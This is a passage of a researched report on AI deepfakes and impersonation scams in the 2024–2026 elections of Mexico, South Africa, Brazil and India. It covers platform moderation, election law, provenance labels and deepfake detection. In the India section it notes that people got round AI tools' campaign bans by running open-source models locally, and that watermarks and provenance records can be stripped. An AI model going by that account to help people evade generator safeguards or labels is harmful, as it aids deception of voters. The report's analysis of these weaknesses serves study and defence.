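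Sheinbaum warned the public on Instagram and said she would take legal action if necessary. According to the OECD's entry, she reported the fraud. But *Generative AI and Its Influence on Mexico’s 2024 Elections* (Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo, 2024) states that no one filed an official complaint and the case went no further. Both accounts could be right if she complained only to the platforms. It is unclear what the platforms did, or whether the swindlers had paid to promote the video. If they posted it without paying and others forwarded it, advertising review could not have stopped it.

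The scammers also used the likenesses of politicians other than Sheinbaum. Becker Castellaro and colleagues describe fake videos of the outgoing president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, promoting Pemex shares and financial apps falsely attributed to Elon Musk. Facebook users had shared this material more than 2,000 times before Reuters checked it. Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo also list a fraudulent land sale in the state of Quintana Roo that used López Obrador's image, and a video in which the interior secretary, Luisa María Alcalde, seemed to recommend an investment programme on Telegram.

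In the last week before the vote on 2 June, an account posing as a news outlet posted AI-generated audio in which Sheinbaum seemed to admit that her campaign was failing in an important state (Value the Markets, *Sexist tropes and misinformation swirl online*). Signatories of the Munich accord had promised to act on this kind of fake, but there seems to be no public record of how the platform responded. The audio almost certainly did not decide the presidency, since Sheinbaum won with 59 percent of the vote against 28 percent for her nearest rival.

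### Whether fraud was more common than election fakes

Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo wrote the main study of AI in the Mexican election for the Eon Institute, a think tank. The study drew on a search of 5,934 news items from January to July 2024, which produced 44 separate cases, and on discussions with 13 experts, one of whom worked for Meta. Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo called malicious electoral use of AI "surprisingly minimal" but described fraud as a significant trend. Becker Castellaro and colleagues also noted that fakes using politicians to sell something, without mentioning the election, received much attention.

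Scams were not necessarily more common than election fakes. Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo list only five cases of fraud, compared with 22 involving copies of candidates' voices or images, and most of the examples they give are attacks in local races. In Acapulco, someone fabricated a conversation in which candidates for local office discussed an alliance with organised crime. In San Luis Potosí, the mayoral candidate Enrique Galindo complained of a video that misrepresented his position on water.

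However, the number of cases is a poor guide to their importance, because a recording heard in only one town counts as much as a scam that circulated nationally for months. The frauds may well have reached more people, but nobody measured the audience for either kind of case.

The 22 may also include genuine recordings. Some are on the list because a politician blamed AI, which politicians have an obvious reason to do. The study gives two examples of politicians falsely blaming AI. Paola Angón, a mayor, called a recording about paying for her re-election a deepfake, but detection tools rated it 95 percent authentic. Vicente Fox, a former president, blamed AI for the spelling mistakes in his tweets. Many of the other supposed deepfakes were made with simple editing tools, so a generator's content filter could not have blocked them.

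At least two female candidates were targeted with fake intimate images. These are hard to place in either category because whoever made them might have wanted to win an election, humiliate a woman, or both.

### The rules that apply to a scam

A fake video of Sheinbaum selling Pemex shares meets one of the two conditions in Meta's disclosure rule, because it realistically shows a real person saying something she did not say. The other condition is that the advertisement must be about politics or a social issue. Any advertisement with a candidate's face is arguably political, but a reviewer might reasonably classify this one as financial. Requiring disclosure would be little use in any case, because someone who lies about an investment will not admit to having used AI.

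The platforms' ordinary bans on fraud and impersonation fit the case better than the disclosure rule does. They forbid the advertisement outright, while the disclosure rule would allow it with a label, and they apply whether or not an election is under way. The scam therefore got through even though the platforms' policies already prohibited it. The platforms had to recognise it, which should be easier with an advertisement that uses a famous face to sell something than with a subtle political lie.

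Read literally, the Munich accord's definition covered the video too, but the companies signed the accord about three weeks after Sheinbaum's warning.

Mexican election law was more useful against parties than against swindlers, because the electoral tribunal has nobody to fine when a swindler uses a false name. The tribunal fined PAN, an opposition party, for an AI-made image of a child in an advertisement that carried the party's name. PAN said the child was not real, but the tribunal could not verify that and ruled that protecting children came first.

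Whether other laws applied depended on what the fake showed. The Olimpia Law reforms provide for three to six years in prison for spreading intimate images without consent. Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo thought the reforms covered AI images, but nobody had applied them to one by November 2024. A 2026 reform on AI cloning protects performers but not the general public, according to Fonseca (2026), in *Mexico’s AI Cloning Law May Not Cover the Case Testing It*. That reform would probably not help a politician whose likeness appears in a scam.

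### The YouTube advertisements

The scam continued after Sheinbaum became president, and by late 2025 it was running as paid advertising on YouTube. The advertisements used AI to imitate her and offered supposed Pemex shares and earnings of up to 100,000 pesos a month. Particle.news' *Mexico Senate Rebukes Google Over AI Deepfake Ads Using President Sheinbaum* reports that YouTube displayed them as "Sponsored". In this case, the fakes had clearly passed Google's review.

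Adán Augusto López, who led the Senate's coordinating body, sent a formal reprimand to Google Mexico's head of government relations for "allowing" the false messages. Google said it had promptly removed the advertisement and permanently suspended the advertiser, and that it was strengthening its systems for detecting deceptive AI advertising. It did not say how long the advertisement had run or how many people had seen it. The identity check matters because a permanent suspension achieves little if the same people can open an account under another name.

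In Riviera Maya News' *Cybercriminals target Mexico with deepfake attacks using public figures*, Julio César Vega Gómez, head of the Mexican Internet Association, said that internet companies neither generated nor promoted the videos and that organised crime was responsible. He was right about who made them. But a company that is paid to show people a video is promoting it in the ordinary sense, even if it does not know that the video is a fraud.

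In its advertising safety report for 2025, Google said it had blocked more than 99 percent of the advertisements that broke its rules before they ran. That rate excludes violations Google never detected. If it blocked 990 bad advertisements in advance, removed ten later and missed another 500, it would report a rate of 99 percent, while the true rate would be 66 percent. The Sheinbaum advertisement was counted only because someone found it. Google also reported that its Gemini models had helped it cut wrongful suspensions of advertisers by 80 percent. That is good for honest businesses, but it does not show how many scammers the company missed.

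California residents got a more direct way to complain in January 2025, when Google added a form for reporting advertisements that might break the state's law on election deepfakes, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates Political Content Policy For CA Residents For Deepfakes* (2025). Even a Mexican version of that form might not have covered an advertisement for a fake investment, since the California law deals with deception in elections.

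In February 2026 Meta sued four advertisers for impersonating celebrities and well-known brands, according to El Economista's *Meta demanda a estafadores por usar "deepfakes" de celebridades en sus plataformas* (2026), which placed the cases in Brazil and China. A lawsuit can make fraud more expensive for people Meta can identify, but it begins only after the advertisements have had their effect.

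### The "anti-meme law"

On 30 September 2026 the Mexican Senate passed a bill that its critics call the "Ley Antimemes", or anti-meme law, with 72 votes in favour, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies (Izquierdo, 2026, *“Ley Antimemes” es aprobada en lo general en el Senado*). The bill sets a prison term of up to five years for using an official institution's identity to deceive people and commit an offence, according to Aristegui Noticias' *‘Ley antimemes’ sanciona a fraudes con imágenes de gobierno*. Luisa María Alcalde, who had appeared in a fake investment video in 2024, explained the penalties.

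The nickname comes from a different reading of the text. Figueroa (2026), in *Senado aprueba la “Ley Antimemes”; Morena niega freno a memear*, described the bill as punishing people with prison for parodies that use the federal government's graphic identity. Morena denied that it would stop people making memes. Alcalde described the bill as requiring someone to deceive and commit an offence, which should protect obvious jokes. Satirists might still hesitate to use a government logo in case a prosecutor mistook the joke for deception.

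Sheinbaum defended the bill on 12 October. She said that a woman in the State of Mexico had asked her whether a video in which Sheinbaum appeared to recommend investing in Pemex was real. She said the law would punish this kind of fraud and had nothing to do with politics (Quadratín Edomex's *Ataja Sheinbaum polémica por 'Ley Antimemes'* (2026)). People were still seeing the same scam almost three years after her first warning.

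Prison sentences may not reach the people who run the campaign. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found similar campaigns in Mexico, Canada, France, Italy, Turkey, the Czech Republic, Singapore, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Their web addresses and methods were so alike that Unit 42 suspected a single criminal group was behind them. If that group works from outside Mexico, a platform that refuses its advertisements can do more to protect Mexicans than a prosecutor can, because the prosecutor has to find the group first.

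## Complaints and takedowns in South Africa

Platforms usually learn about a harmful post only after publication, from their own software or from a complaint. South African voters could complain through Real411, a public website that the non-profit Media Monitoring Africa launched in 2019 with the country's Electoral Commission. When South Africans voted on 29 May 2024, Real411 was the official channel for reporting online harms, and a voluntary agreement connected it to three of the largest platform companies.

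### From a complaint to a takedown

Voters can submit complaints about online posts to Real411 for free. According to Media Monitoring Africa's *Tracking Trends from Real411* (2024), a complaint qualifies if the post is online, concerns the election and could reasonably count as disinformation, hate speech, incitement or harassment of journalists. For example, a voter could submit a TikTok post repeating the 2024 rumour that the pens at polling stations contained disappearing ink so that officials could change the ballots later.

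Three reviewers with media, technical and legal expertise then assess the complaint. For disinformation, they use the test from South Africa's Electoral Act, which requires that the person who published the false statement intended to disrupt the election, to influence it by creating hostility or fear, or to affect its conduct or outcome. The reviewers also consider whether the public interest favours leaving the post up. A senior staff member makes the final decision, and Real411 publishes it with reasons. Anyone who disagrees can appeal to a panel led by Zak Yacoob, a retired judge of the Constitutional Court.

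The Electoral Commission can see the complaints, but the Supreme Court of Appeal ruled in 2021 that it cannot find anyone in breach of the electoral code or punish them. It can only try to settle a dispute or refer it to a court. The commission worked less closely with Real411 in 2024 than in earlier elections, partly because of that judgment and partly because it was fighting at least 17 court cases.

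If the reviewers uphold the complaint, Real411 can escalate it to the platform, which decides under its own rules. Real411's findings are not binding, so TikTok could leave up a post that the reviewers thought met the legal test for a crime.

Google, Meta and TikTok signed the cooperation framework with the commission and Media Monitoring Africa in July 2023. Meta also gave both organisations a "trusted flagger" profile, through which they could send it election complaints. X refused an invitation to join, although it signed the Munich accord in February 2024.

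### The complaints of 2024

Media Monitoring Africa gives the number of election complaints to Real411 as 286 in one place and 289 in another, or about one for every 100,000 registered voters. Real411 received 99 in the 2019 national election and 50 in the 2021 local elections. In Context's *Lies, damned lies and dodgy data*, Media Monitoring Africa's director, William Bird, spoke of a roughly six-fold increase. That fits a comparison with 2021, but complaints slightly less than tripled since 2019.

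The reviewers upheld 53 percent of the disinformation complaints they assessed. The table shows where the posts appeared.

| Service | Owner signed the framework | All complaints | Disinformation complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | No | 63% | 68% |
| TikTok | Yes | 11% | 15% |
| WhatsApp | Yes | 10% | 8% |
| Facebook | Yes | 6% | 6% |
| Instagram | Yes | 3% | 0% |
| YouTube | Yes | 2% | 1% |
| Other websites | | 4% | 1% |

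More than two thirds of the disinformation complaints concerned the one large platform that had not signed the agreement, and 22 percent concerned TikTok, Facebook, Instagram or YouTube. If the reviewers upheld complaints about these four services at the average rate, the three signatories that run them had at most about 35 upheld disinformation complaints there during the national election.

Media Monitoring Africa wrote that it had "little information" about what action platforms took on escalated complaints or how long they needed, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a removal rate or a typical response time. The 53 percent figure measures how often complainants were right, and it would be the same if the platforms had ignored every referral.

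Media Monitoring Africa also did not publish the share of complaints that involved AI. The examples it printed are mostly accusations of vote rigging and attacks on the commission's deputy chair, Janet Love. People could have written nearly all of them without AI.

### Donald Trump's endorsement

The best-known deepfake of the campaign appeared on X, which was outside the framework. On 9 March 2024, Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla shared a video in which Donald Trump seemed to urge South Africans to vote for the uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) Party. She was a prominent figure in the party, and her father, former president Jacob Zuma, led it.

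Van Damme, in *Disinformation, governance and the South African election*, called the picture shoddy but found the voice convincing, including the mistakes a foreigner might make in pronouncing African-language words. Its maker allegedly used Parrot AI, which lets users pick a celebrity from a menu and type a script. Checking uploaded recordings, as ElevenLabs does for voice clones, could not have stopped this because the user doesn't upload one. Parrot AI also let users remove its watermark.

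The post had more than 150,000 views, according to DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections*. Many users immediately called the video fake, but some were unsure. Van Damme thought people had rejected it mainly because Trump was unlikely to endorse a South African party, and less because of any flaw they could see or hear. At least two users replied with their own Parrot AI fakes, in which Trump told people to vote for one of MK's rivals.

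Zuma-Sambudla added several laughing emojis, so DFRLab concluded that she seemed to know the video was fake. Van Damme took the post more seriously because Zuma-Sambudla never told her followers the video was fake and, according to Van Damme, had amplified disinformation before. Both readings may be right, since someone can share a video as a joke and still be content for a few people to believe it.

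Africa Check, a South African fact-checking organisation, published an article calling the video doctored. X attached a "manipulated media" label to the post. There is no report that X removed it, and DFRLab described only the label when it reviewed the election two months after the vote. A label may have been a reasonable response to such an implausible clip, but it is unclear when X added it or how many of the 150,000 views came with a warning.

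In a submission to a United Nations expert on freedom of expression, Media Monitoring Africa (2025) later cited the video as an example of digital tools creating a false narrative. The organisation did not say whether anyone had reported the video to Real411. A complaint would have achieved little, because X had not agreed to act on referrals.

### Other AI clips

TikTok had a rule that fitted the Trump video exactly. It banned AI-generated content that showed public figures endorsing a political view. Two other fakes of famous Americans first appeared on TikTok and later disappeared from it, though the uploader may have deleted one of them:

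- In one, President Joe Biden threatened sanctions if the ruling African National Congress (ANC) won. Copies appeared on Facebook and X, and people also sent the video to Africa Check's tip line on WhatsApp.
- In the other, the rapper Eminem cursed the ANC beside a flag of the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), an opposition party. An account reposted it on Instagram as "humour", and Instagram added a "False information" label with a link to Africa Check's article.

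Instagram's label shows that Meta's fact-checking system worked as the company had described. Removing the Biden video from one platform could not stop anyone who had saved the clip from uploading it elsewhere. How long either video stayed on TikTok is not public.

Fakes also targeted local politicians. One of President Cyril Ramaphosa announcing a controversial plan for the energy crisis had been circulating since August 2023. Glynnis Breytenbach of the Democratic Alliance, then the main opposition party, dismissed an audio clip of herself as "not even a good fake". Africa Check's *Expectations versus reality* (2024) describes the impersonations its fact-checkers encountered as glitchy and robotic. Some still carried the watermark of the tool that made them. People nevertheless viewed the impersonations hundreds of thousands of times.

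A picture with no famous person in it was more convincing. On 21 April an artist posted an image of a potholed road below Cape Town's Table Mountain and labelled it AI art. By 6 May it was on Facebook without the label, as apparent evidence that the province was badly run. Neither TikTok's rule on public figures nor a list of protected faces would have covered it.

*Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections* (Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen, 2024) found few examples of AI disinformation and concluded that it had probably not had a significant effect. Van Damme had warned in March that the Trump video might be an early sign of something larger. The study could count only the cases that somebody had identified, and researchers see very little of what circulates on WhatsApp, which almost all South African internet users use.

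Africa Check came to a similar view from its daily work. Most of the false information it saw used real pictures with false captions, invented documents or crude edits, which removing deepfakes would not have addressed. One series of posts, for example, presented a May Day gathering in the Caribbean as an MK rally.

### Requests for information about staff and plans

South African groups tried to find out how many people the platforms had assigned to the election and what those people would do. In February 2024, before the vote, the Campaign for Free Expression, a non-profit, wrote to the companies asking for details of their plans against disinformation. When none of them replied, it sent formal requests under access-to-information law.

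According to Context, all the platforms replied that South African law did not cover them and that the data was not in the country. They sent some information, which the campaign called "generic" and "inadequate". The campaign asked South Africa's Information Regulator to intervene and was still waiting for a response in June, after the vote.

The Legal Resources Centre (LRC), which had helped to test the platforms' advertising review, also examined the published election plans of Google, Meta and TikTok. Its *Analysis of the election plans against international best practices* compared them with two sets of guidelines. The European Commission wrote one for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union. The Commission asks these platforms to set up well-resourced teams with local knowledge, adopt measures for each election, label AI content, cooperate with authorities,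 prepare for incidents and publish a review afterwards. The other set came from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, a non-profit that advises election authorities.

None of the three plans included a public review after the election. On staff, the companies gave either worldwide totals or no totals at all:

| Company | What it disclosed about its staff |
|---|---|
| Meta | 40,000 people working on safety and security worldwide, including 15,000 content reviewers in more than 70 languages |
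| Google | Teams with local knowledge and language skills, but no numbers |
| TikTok | Specialised misinformation moderators and local teams, but no numbers |

Meta's total is large, but it doesn't show how many of the people counted could read Zulu. LRC also cited a press report that Google had cut about ten jobs from a trust and safety team of roughly 250 early in 2024. LRC found that Google had mostly applied its existing global policies to the election, with few changes for South Africa. LRC compared only companies that had published election plans, so it left out X.

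LRC compared the companies' written plans, but a good plan is weak evidence of good moderation, as the advertising test had shown. LRC itself acknowledged that without a review after the election, it was difficult to measure whether the partnerships had removed any disinformation.

Researchers could not get the missing information by examining the posts themselves. TikTok offered researchers a data connection only in parts of Europe and the United States. Meta pointed South Africans to its Content Library, which dozens of digital rights groups had criticised as hard to access and use. A dozen organisations asked the platforms for open access. Bird compared the companies to a car dealer who includes an airbag in North America but sells South Africans the same car without a seatbelt. Scott Timcke of the think tank Research ICT Africa cautioned that data would not solve everything, because most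 South African politics happens off social media.

### The local elections of November 2026

South Africa changed the rules for parties before its next elections, on 4 November 2026, but left the platforms' obligations largely unchanged. In September the commission issued a Disinformation Code, as Media Monitoring Africa had recommended after the 2024 vote. ITWeb's *IEC gazettes code to tackle election disinformation* (2026) reports that the code requires parties and candidates to label AI-generated content clearly before distributing it. They must also correct a falsehood within 36 hours of learning about it, and report online disinformation to Real411 within the same period.

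The code also covers people who act on a party's instructions or authority, or for reward, but not ordinary supporters acting alone. If a candidate or party official shared a video like Trump's endorsement without a label today, the commission could take the case to the Electoral Court, which can impose sanctions.

The commission renewed its framework with Google, Meta and TikTok in October, and Microsoft joined. X was not a partner. According to SAnews' *IEC enters into partnership to counter disinformation* (2026), platforms should acknowledge the commission's referrals and process them quickly, but in line with their own policies. These terms are weaker than the "instantaneous remedial action against disinformation peddlers" that Sy Mamabolo, the chief electoral officer, said the partnership made possible. The published summary gives no deadline in hours, although the code sets one for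 parties.

Complaints rose sharply, to more than 700 two weeks before the vote, and many involved misused photographs and AI-generated content (Patel, 2026, *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints, enlists Google, Meta and TikTok*). The day after the vote, ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026) reported only 34 complaints, probably because it covered just the last few days. X still accounted for most of these, with 20, followed by TikTok with eight and Facebook and WhatsApp with three each. The commission still had no agreement with X.

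Real411 also depends on voters recognising a fake. In the commission's survey, the share of respondents who felt confident they could fell from 62 percent in 2023 to 52 percent in 2025/26, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Only 18 percent said they regularly checked election information before liking or sharing it.

### Brazil's binding rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court has much more power than South Africa's commission because it writes binding rules for elections and judges cases under them. In February 2024 it banned deepfakes from campaign advertising and required labels on other AI-generated campaign material. Candidates who broke the deepfake ban could lose their registration or their seat. Platforms became liable if they failed to remove certain prohibited content immediately during the election period. The court kept the deepfake ban for 2026 and added restrictions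 on chatbots.

Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, also seeks the platforms' cooperation. TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026), a court notice, announced partnerships with platforms in July and quoted Justice Kassio Nunes Marques calling for a clear division of responsibilities. Unlike in South Africa, a Brazilian judge can still issue an order if cooperation fails.

Brazilian judges used the rules often in 2026. Researchers found 403 electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, and the number rose by 356 percent in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026*. The count predates the October vote, so it leaves out the end of the campaign. It also measures court activity, which depends on how readily rival campaigns sue as well as on how many fakes circulate. A decision might order a removal or reject the complaint, and the total does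 not show how quickly platforms complied.

Campaigns had been subject to the ban for two and a half years without an agreed definition when the court settled what it covered, about a month before the vote and on the same day it ruled on the Bolsonaro avatar. More than 50 cases could depend on the definition, including cases over videos that faked political endorsements and reports of nonexistent polls, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). The judges limited the ban to highly realistic content in election advertising, according to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026).

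That definition would have covered few of the South African fakes. The Trump video asked people to vote for a party, and a party figure shared it, so a Brazilian judge might well have treated it as advertising. But its poor picture quality could have made it too unrealistic to meet the definition, despite the convincing voice. The pothole fakes showed no person. Most of the false posts that Africa Check saw did not use AI, so a ban on deepfakes would not have applied to them either, although Brazil has other rules against election falsehoods.

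Binding law would have made the most difference on X, which could decline to join South Africa's framework. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X nationwide for more than five weeks in 2024 after the company defied its orders, and X returned only after it complied. The block gave the court power over the platform, but it also cut off, during a municipal election campaign, millions of people who had broken no rule.

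South Africa tried a tougher approach before its 2024 vote. The Film and Publication Board, which classifies films and online content, issued a notice that made distributing misinformation or disinformation an offence and allowed the board to impose fines. Media Monitoring Africa, which wanted platforms to do more, joined others in challenging the notice in court, arguing that it was vague and would restrict political speech. The board withdrew it. Brazil's deepfake ban is less open to that objection because it covers realistic fakes in campaign advertising and leaves ordinary false statements to other laws.

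## Detecting and labelling political deepfakes in India

Brazil's ban on realistic deepfakes in campaign advertising can work only if someone can tell which recordings are synthetic. Indian fact-checkers faced that problem in 2024, when parties openly bought synthetic videos and voters received them alongside satire and deliberate fakes. Developers' safeguards were of limited help because small local studios made many of the best-known videos and some makers used tools that no large company controlled.

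### The studios and their customers

The best-known studio was Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions, a nine-person company in the small town of Pushkar, Rajasthan. Its founder, Divyendra Singh Jadoun, started with an Instagram account called "The Indian Deepfaker". *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India* (Shukla, 2024) reports that a face swap used to take Jadoun seven days. By 2024 he needed one photograph, a target video, less than three minutes and less than $5.

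Shukla cites an estimate that parties would spend more than $50 million on AI-generated campaign material. The Center for Media Studies, an Indian non-profit, expected the whole election to cost $16 billion, so AI-generated material would have accounted for about 0.3 percent of spending. At Jadoun's costs, $50 million could still pay for a great many videos.

Some of the most elaborate deepfakes showed dead leaders speaking. M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, appeared by video at a book launch and at his party's youth conference in January 2024. Senthil Nayagam, whose Chennai company Muonium made the video, said in Local Samosa's *Deepfakes in Lok Sabha Elections 2024* that he charged 700,000 rupees (about $8,400). He used clips from the 1980s because Karunanidhi had looked and sounded better then. In the same article, Nayagam said the party had approached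 him, but he told Shukla that the film industry had ordered a video for a private book launch. He may have been describing two commissions.

Nayagam's sales argument was that a synthetic leader costs less than a rally. "Bringing crowds is a difficult thing," he said in eNCA's *Ghost in the machine*. Other customers wanted an endorsement from the dead:

- In February 2024 the party of J. Jayalalithaa, Karunanidhi's great rival, posted a minute of audio on X in which her cloned voice sought support for her successor. She had died in 2016.
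- A video showed the late H. Vasanthakumar backing his son, who was standing for his father's old seat in parliament, according to Index on Censorship's *How artificial intelligence is influencing elections in India* (2024).
- Jadoun's studio made a clip of the late Y.S. Rajasekhara Reddy endorsing his son. Nobody posted it officially, but users shared it widely, according to Outlook India's *Deepfakes Take Center Stage In India's Elections*.

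Living politicians used cloned voices to phone voters individually. Outlook India describes AI-generated calls from local and national leaders to lakhs of voters (a lakh is 100,000). In some calls, the software asked people about problems in their area and answered in their language. Jadoun showed Shukla a sample call and told her that the technology was a hundred times more dangerous than deepfakes. A phone call can't display a visible label, and no platform reviews it.

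Officials of the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) also cloned the voice of Delhi's chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, and used it to read out a message he had supposedly written in custody. Imran Khan's party had done much the same in Pakistan.

### The makers' tools and limits

In *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones*, Jadoun told Rebelo (2024) that many websites would clone ten voices for less than five dollars. He thought parties no longer needed a company like his for unethical work because anybody could do it.

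More skilled makers could avoid commercial services altogether. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 37 people in India just after the election, including political consultants, influencers and fact-checkers. Technologists said they got around the restrictions in AI tools by running open-source models on their own machines, where OpenAI's and Midjourney's bans on campaigning did not apply.

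Commercial safeguards seem to have restrained less skilled users. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that they saw fewer voice clones from ElevenLabs after the company introduced a fee of only $1 a month, which tied each user to a payment account in their name. This is an impression, not a count, and some users may have moved to a free competitor. Still, it suggests that a customer check can deter people even when it does not examine what they make.

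Fear of the law also held makers back. Jadoun added a visible watermark to his work after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal and Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke against the technology. He claims to have refused 50 to 70 unsavoury requests, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections*. One client wanted him to turn a genuine but embarrassing video of a candidate into a convincing deepfake, so that the allegations would look false. Jadoun stopped taking political work after the second of the seven voting phases. However, makers who describe their scruples to researchers and reporters are probably more careful than average.

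Daepp and colleagues sort synthetic portraits of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious and whether the portrait is flattering. They use "deepfake" more narrowly than usual, only for portraits in the last row of this table.

| Their term | Use of AI | Portrait | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft fake | Obvious | Flattering | Modi's likeness on a dancing rapper |
| Auth fake | Hidden | Flattering, with the subject's approval | A candidate's speech dubbed into another language |
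| Deep roast | Obvious | Mocking | Two opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure |
| Deepfake | Hidden | Damaging | A speech altered to include a controversial statement |

An AI label would add little to the two obvious kinds. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, told the researchers that his team had made a picture of a candidate "more cartoony" so that nobody would think it was real. People who understood the message did not care whether the image was genuine. Labels matter most for the two hidden kinds, but the maker of a damaging fake has a strong incentive not to add one.

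### How provenance labels get lost

Under the C2PA standard, a tool attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the content. A platform can later check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the file, and they won't match if somebody has altered the content.

Somebody who wants to deceive voters can remove this record instead of forging it. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many apps drop it when they compress uploaded pictures and videos. The resulting file looks like any other unlabelled file.

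A hidden watermark such as Google's SynthID is harder to lose because it is part of the content. The generator makes many tiny changes to the pixels or sound, in a pattern that matching software can recognise even after some cropping or compression. But software that recognises one company's watermark usually cannot read another's, and Daepp and colleagues write that determined users can remove any existing watermark. They still recommend visible marks by default, because many creators would leave them in place and removing one could later help prove in court that somebody meant to deceive.

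Neither method helps when a tool adds no mark, and a model running on a studio's own computer may not add one. A missing label is therefore not evidence that a recording is genuine.

Visible disclaimers had limited success in the 2024 campaign. Archis Chowdhury of BOOM told New Lines Magazine that most of the satirical face swaps circulated without any. Shukla doubted that disclaimers worked even when makers used them, because people quickly share entertaining clips from someone they trust.

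In November 2023 Modi complained about a video that he called a deepfake of him performing the Garba, a traditional dance, and reportedly asked OpenAI to flag such material. No developer could have labelled the video, because it was genuine footage of a man known as the prime minister's lookalike, as *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026) points out.

Provenance records may be more useful for proving that a recording is real. A camera app can sign a video when it is filmed, and anyone can then check that it has not changed. Several journalists told Daepp and colleagues that they wanted a quick way to verify such data during breaking events. A candidate like the one who approached Jadoun would find it harder to dismiss a signed recording as AI-generated.

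### How detectors work and fail

A detector is a classifier trained on many real and synthetic recordings. It detects traces that generators tend to leave, such as unnatural transitions between sounds or blurring around the mouth, so it can be used on recordings that their maker did not mark.

Those traces are faint, and ordinary handling of a file can hide them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* describes two cases from outside the West handled by the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of forensic experts run by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video. One was a video of an Israeli strike in Tehran, filmed from a monitor showing security-camera footage. The other was leaked audio in which Bolivia's former president Evo Morales supposedly planned to disrupt an election. The experts received only a recording of that audio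 playing on another device. Re-recording a file in this way removes its metadata and blurs the traces a detector relies on.

Detectors also depend on their training data. Sam Gregory, who was WITNESS's programme director, told the Reuters Institute that a detector is often specific to one way of making a fake, and that its result is a signal at best. Older deepfakes usually put a false face or voice on real footage of someone facing the camera, so detectors concentrated on faces. By 2025, tools such as OpenAI's Sora 2 could generate a whole scene without real footage, and researchers began to test detectors on the full frame, according to Shaastra's *Believe it or not*.

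Language causes similar problems in audio detection. A detector trained mostly on English speech has had little exposure to genuine Tamil or Bhojpuri. Shaikh (2025) reported in *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* that detection tools were still inconsistent across languages. Rakesh Dubbudu, founder of the Hyderabad fact-checking group Factly, added that existing detectors could not give conclusive results for videos shorter than ten seconds, which were becoming more common.

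Deepfake generators also handled Indian languages poorly in 2024. Mayank Vatsa, whose department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur built a detector called Itisaar, told Rebelo that most tools for making deepfakes focused on English. Few people could afford to train one that matched Hindi speech convincingly to a speaker's lips. Poor support for Indian languages made detection less reliable, but it also made the fakes less convincing. The fakes will probably improve before detection does, because companies can earn more from selling synthetic Hindi speech than from detecting it.

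In a case from Tamil Nadu, expert analysis gave voters more than a politician's denial to judge whether recordings of him were real. In 2023, K. Annamalai of the BJP released two recordings in which P. Thiagarajan, a minister from a rival party, seemed to accuse his own colleagues of corruption. Thiagarajan said they were AI fabrications. The news site Rest of World asked three independent experts, including WITNESS's group, to examine both recordings. They concluded that someone might have tampered with the first but that the second was authentic.

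These cases show why detectors fail, but they do not give an error rate for Hindi, Tamil or any other Indian language. To measure one, researchers would need a large set of recordings of known origin in that language, including copies that had passed through WhatsApp several times. They would also have to repeat the test for new generators, since an error rate from 2024 is weak evidence of how well detectors handle the video tools of 2026.

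### One clip's path through the WhatsApp tipline

Indian fact-checkers combined detection tools with human experts in the Deepfakes Analysis Unit. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of fact-checking and media organisations, opened the unit to the public through a WhatsApp tipline on 25 March 2024, less than a month before voting began. Voters could use the tipline to submit suspicious recordings from private chats for checking. Meta provided the unit's first funding.

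Suppose a voter in Hyderabad receives a video of a television anchor announcing that one party is far ahead. She forwards it to the tipline, where a bot guides her through the submission and offers short videos, in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu, on how to recognise synthetic media. Staff then review the clip and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools.

Pamposh Raina, who heads the unit, explains in *Year of elections* (2024) that if at least three tools indicate AI manipulation, the unit sends the clip to outside forensic and detection experts. After the experts reply, her staff write a report on whether the clip is synthetic or authentic, publish it on the unit's website and send it to the voter. They add any fact-checks by the unit's partners, which included 12 media organisations, because the unit itself judges only how a recording was made, not whether its claims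 are true.

Requiring three tools to agree protects genuine recordings, but it can let difficult fakes through. Raina does not say how many tools the unit usually runs. Suppose it runs five, and each has the same chance p of flagging a clip, independently of the others. The chance that at least three flag it is:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each tool flags 70 percent of fakes, 84 percent of fakes reach the experts. If each tool wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine clips, fewer than 1 percent of genuine clips reach them. Both results are better than a single tool's. But if background music cut each tool's detection rate to 40 percent, only 32 percent of fakes would reach the experts. Real tools are also not independent, because several may have been trained on similar recordings and so miss the same fakes.

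Raina's account supports the concern about music and noise. AI-generated speech was harder to identify than other material, Raina writes, especially when mixed with other sounds. Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026) also lists contradictory results from detection tools as a main difficulty. Tattle has organised the unit's records into a dataset for researchers.

Raina gives no turnaround time either. The nearest figure comes from the journalist Nilesh Christopher, who told New Lines Magazine that no disputed clip had taken Indian fact-checkers more than "like two days". That was fast compared with earlier elections, when they had no forensic tools of their own, but a two-day check of a recording that appeared the evening before a vote would finish after the polls had closed.

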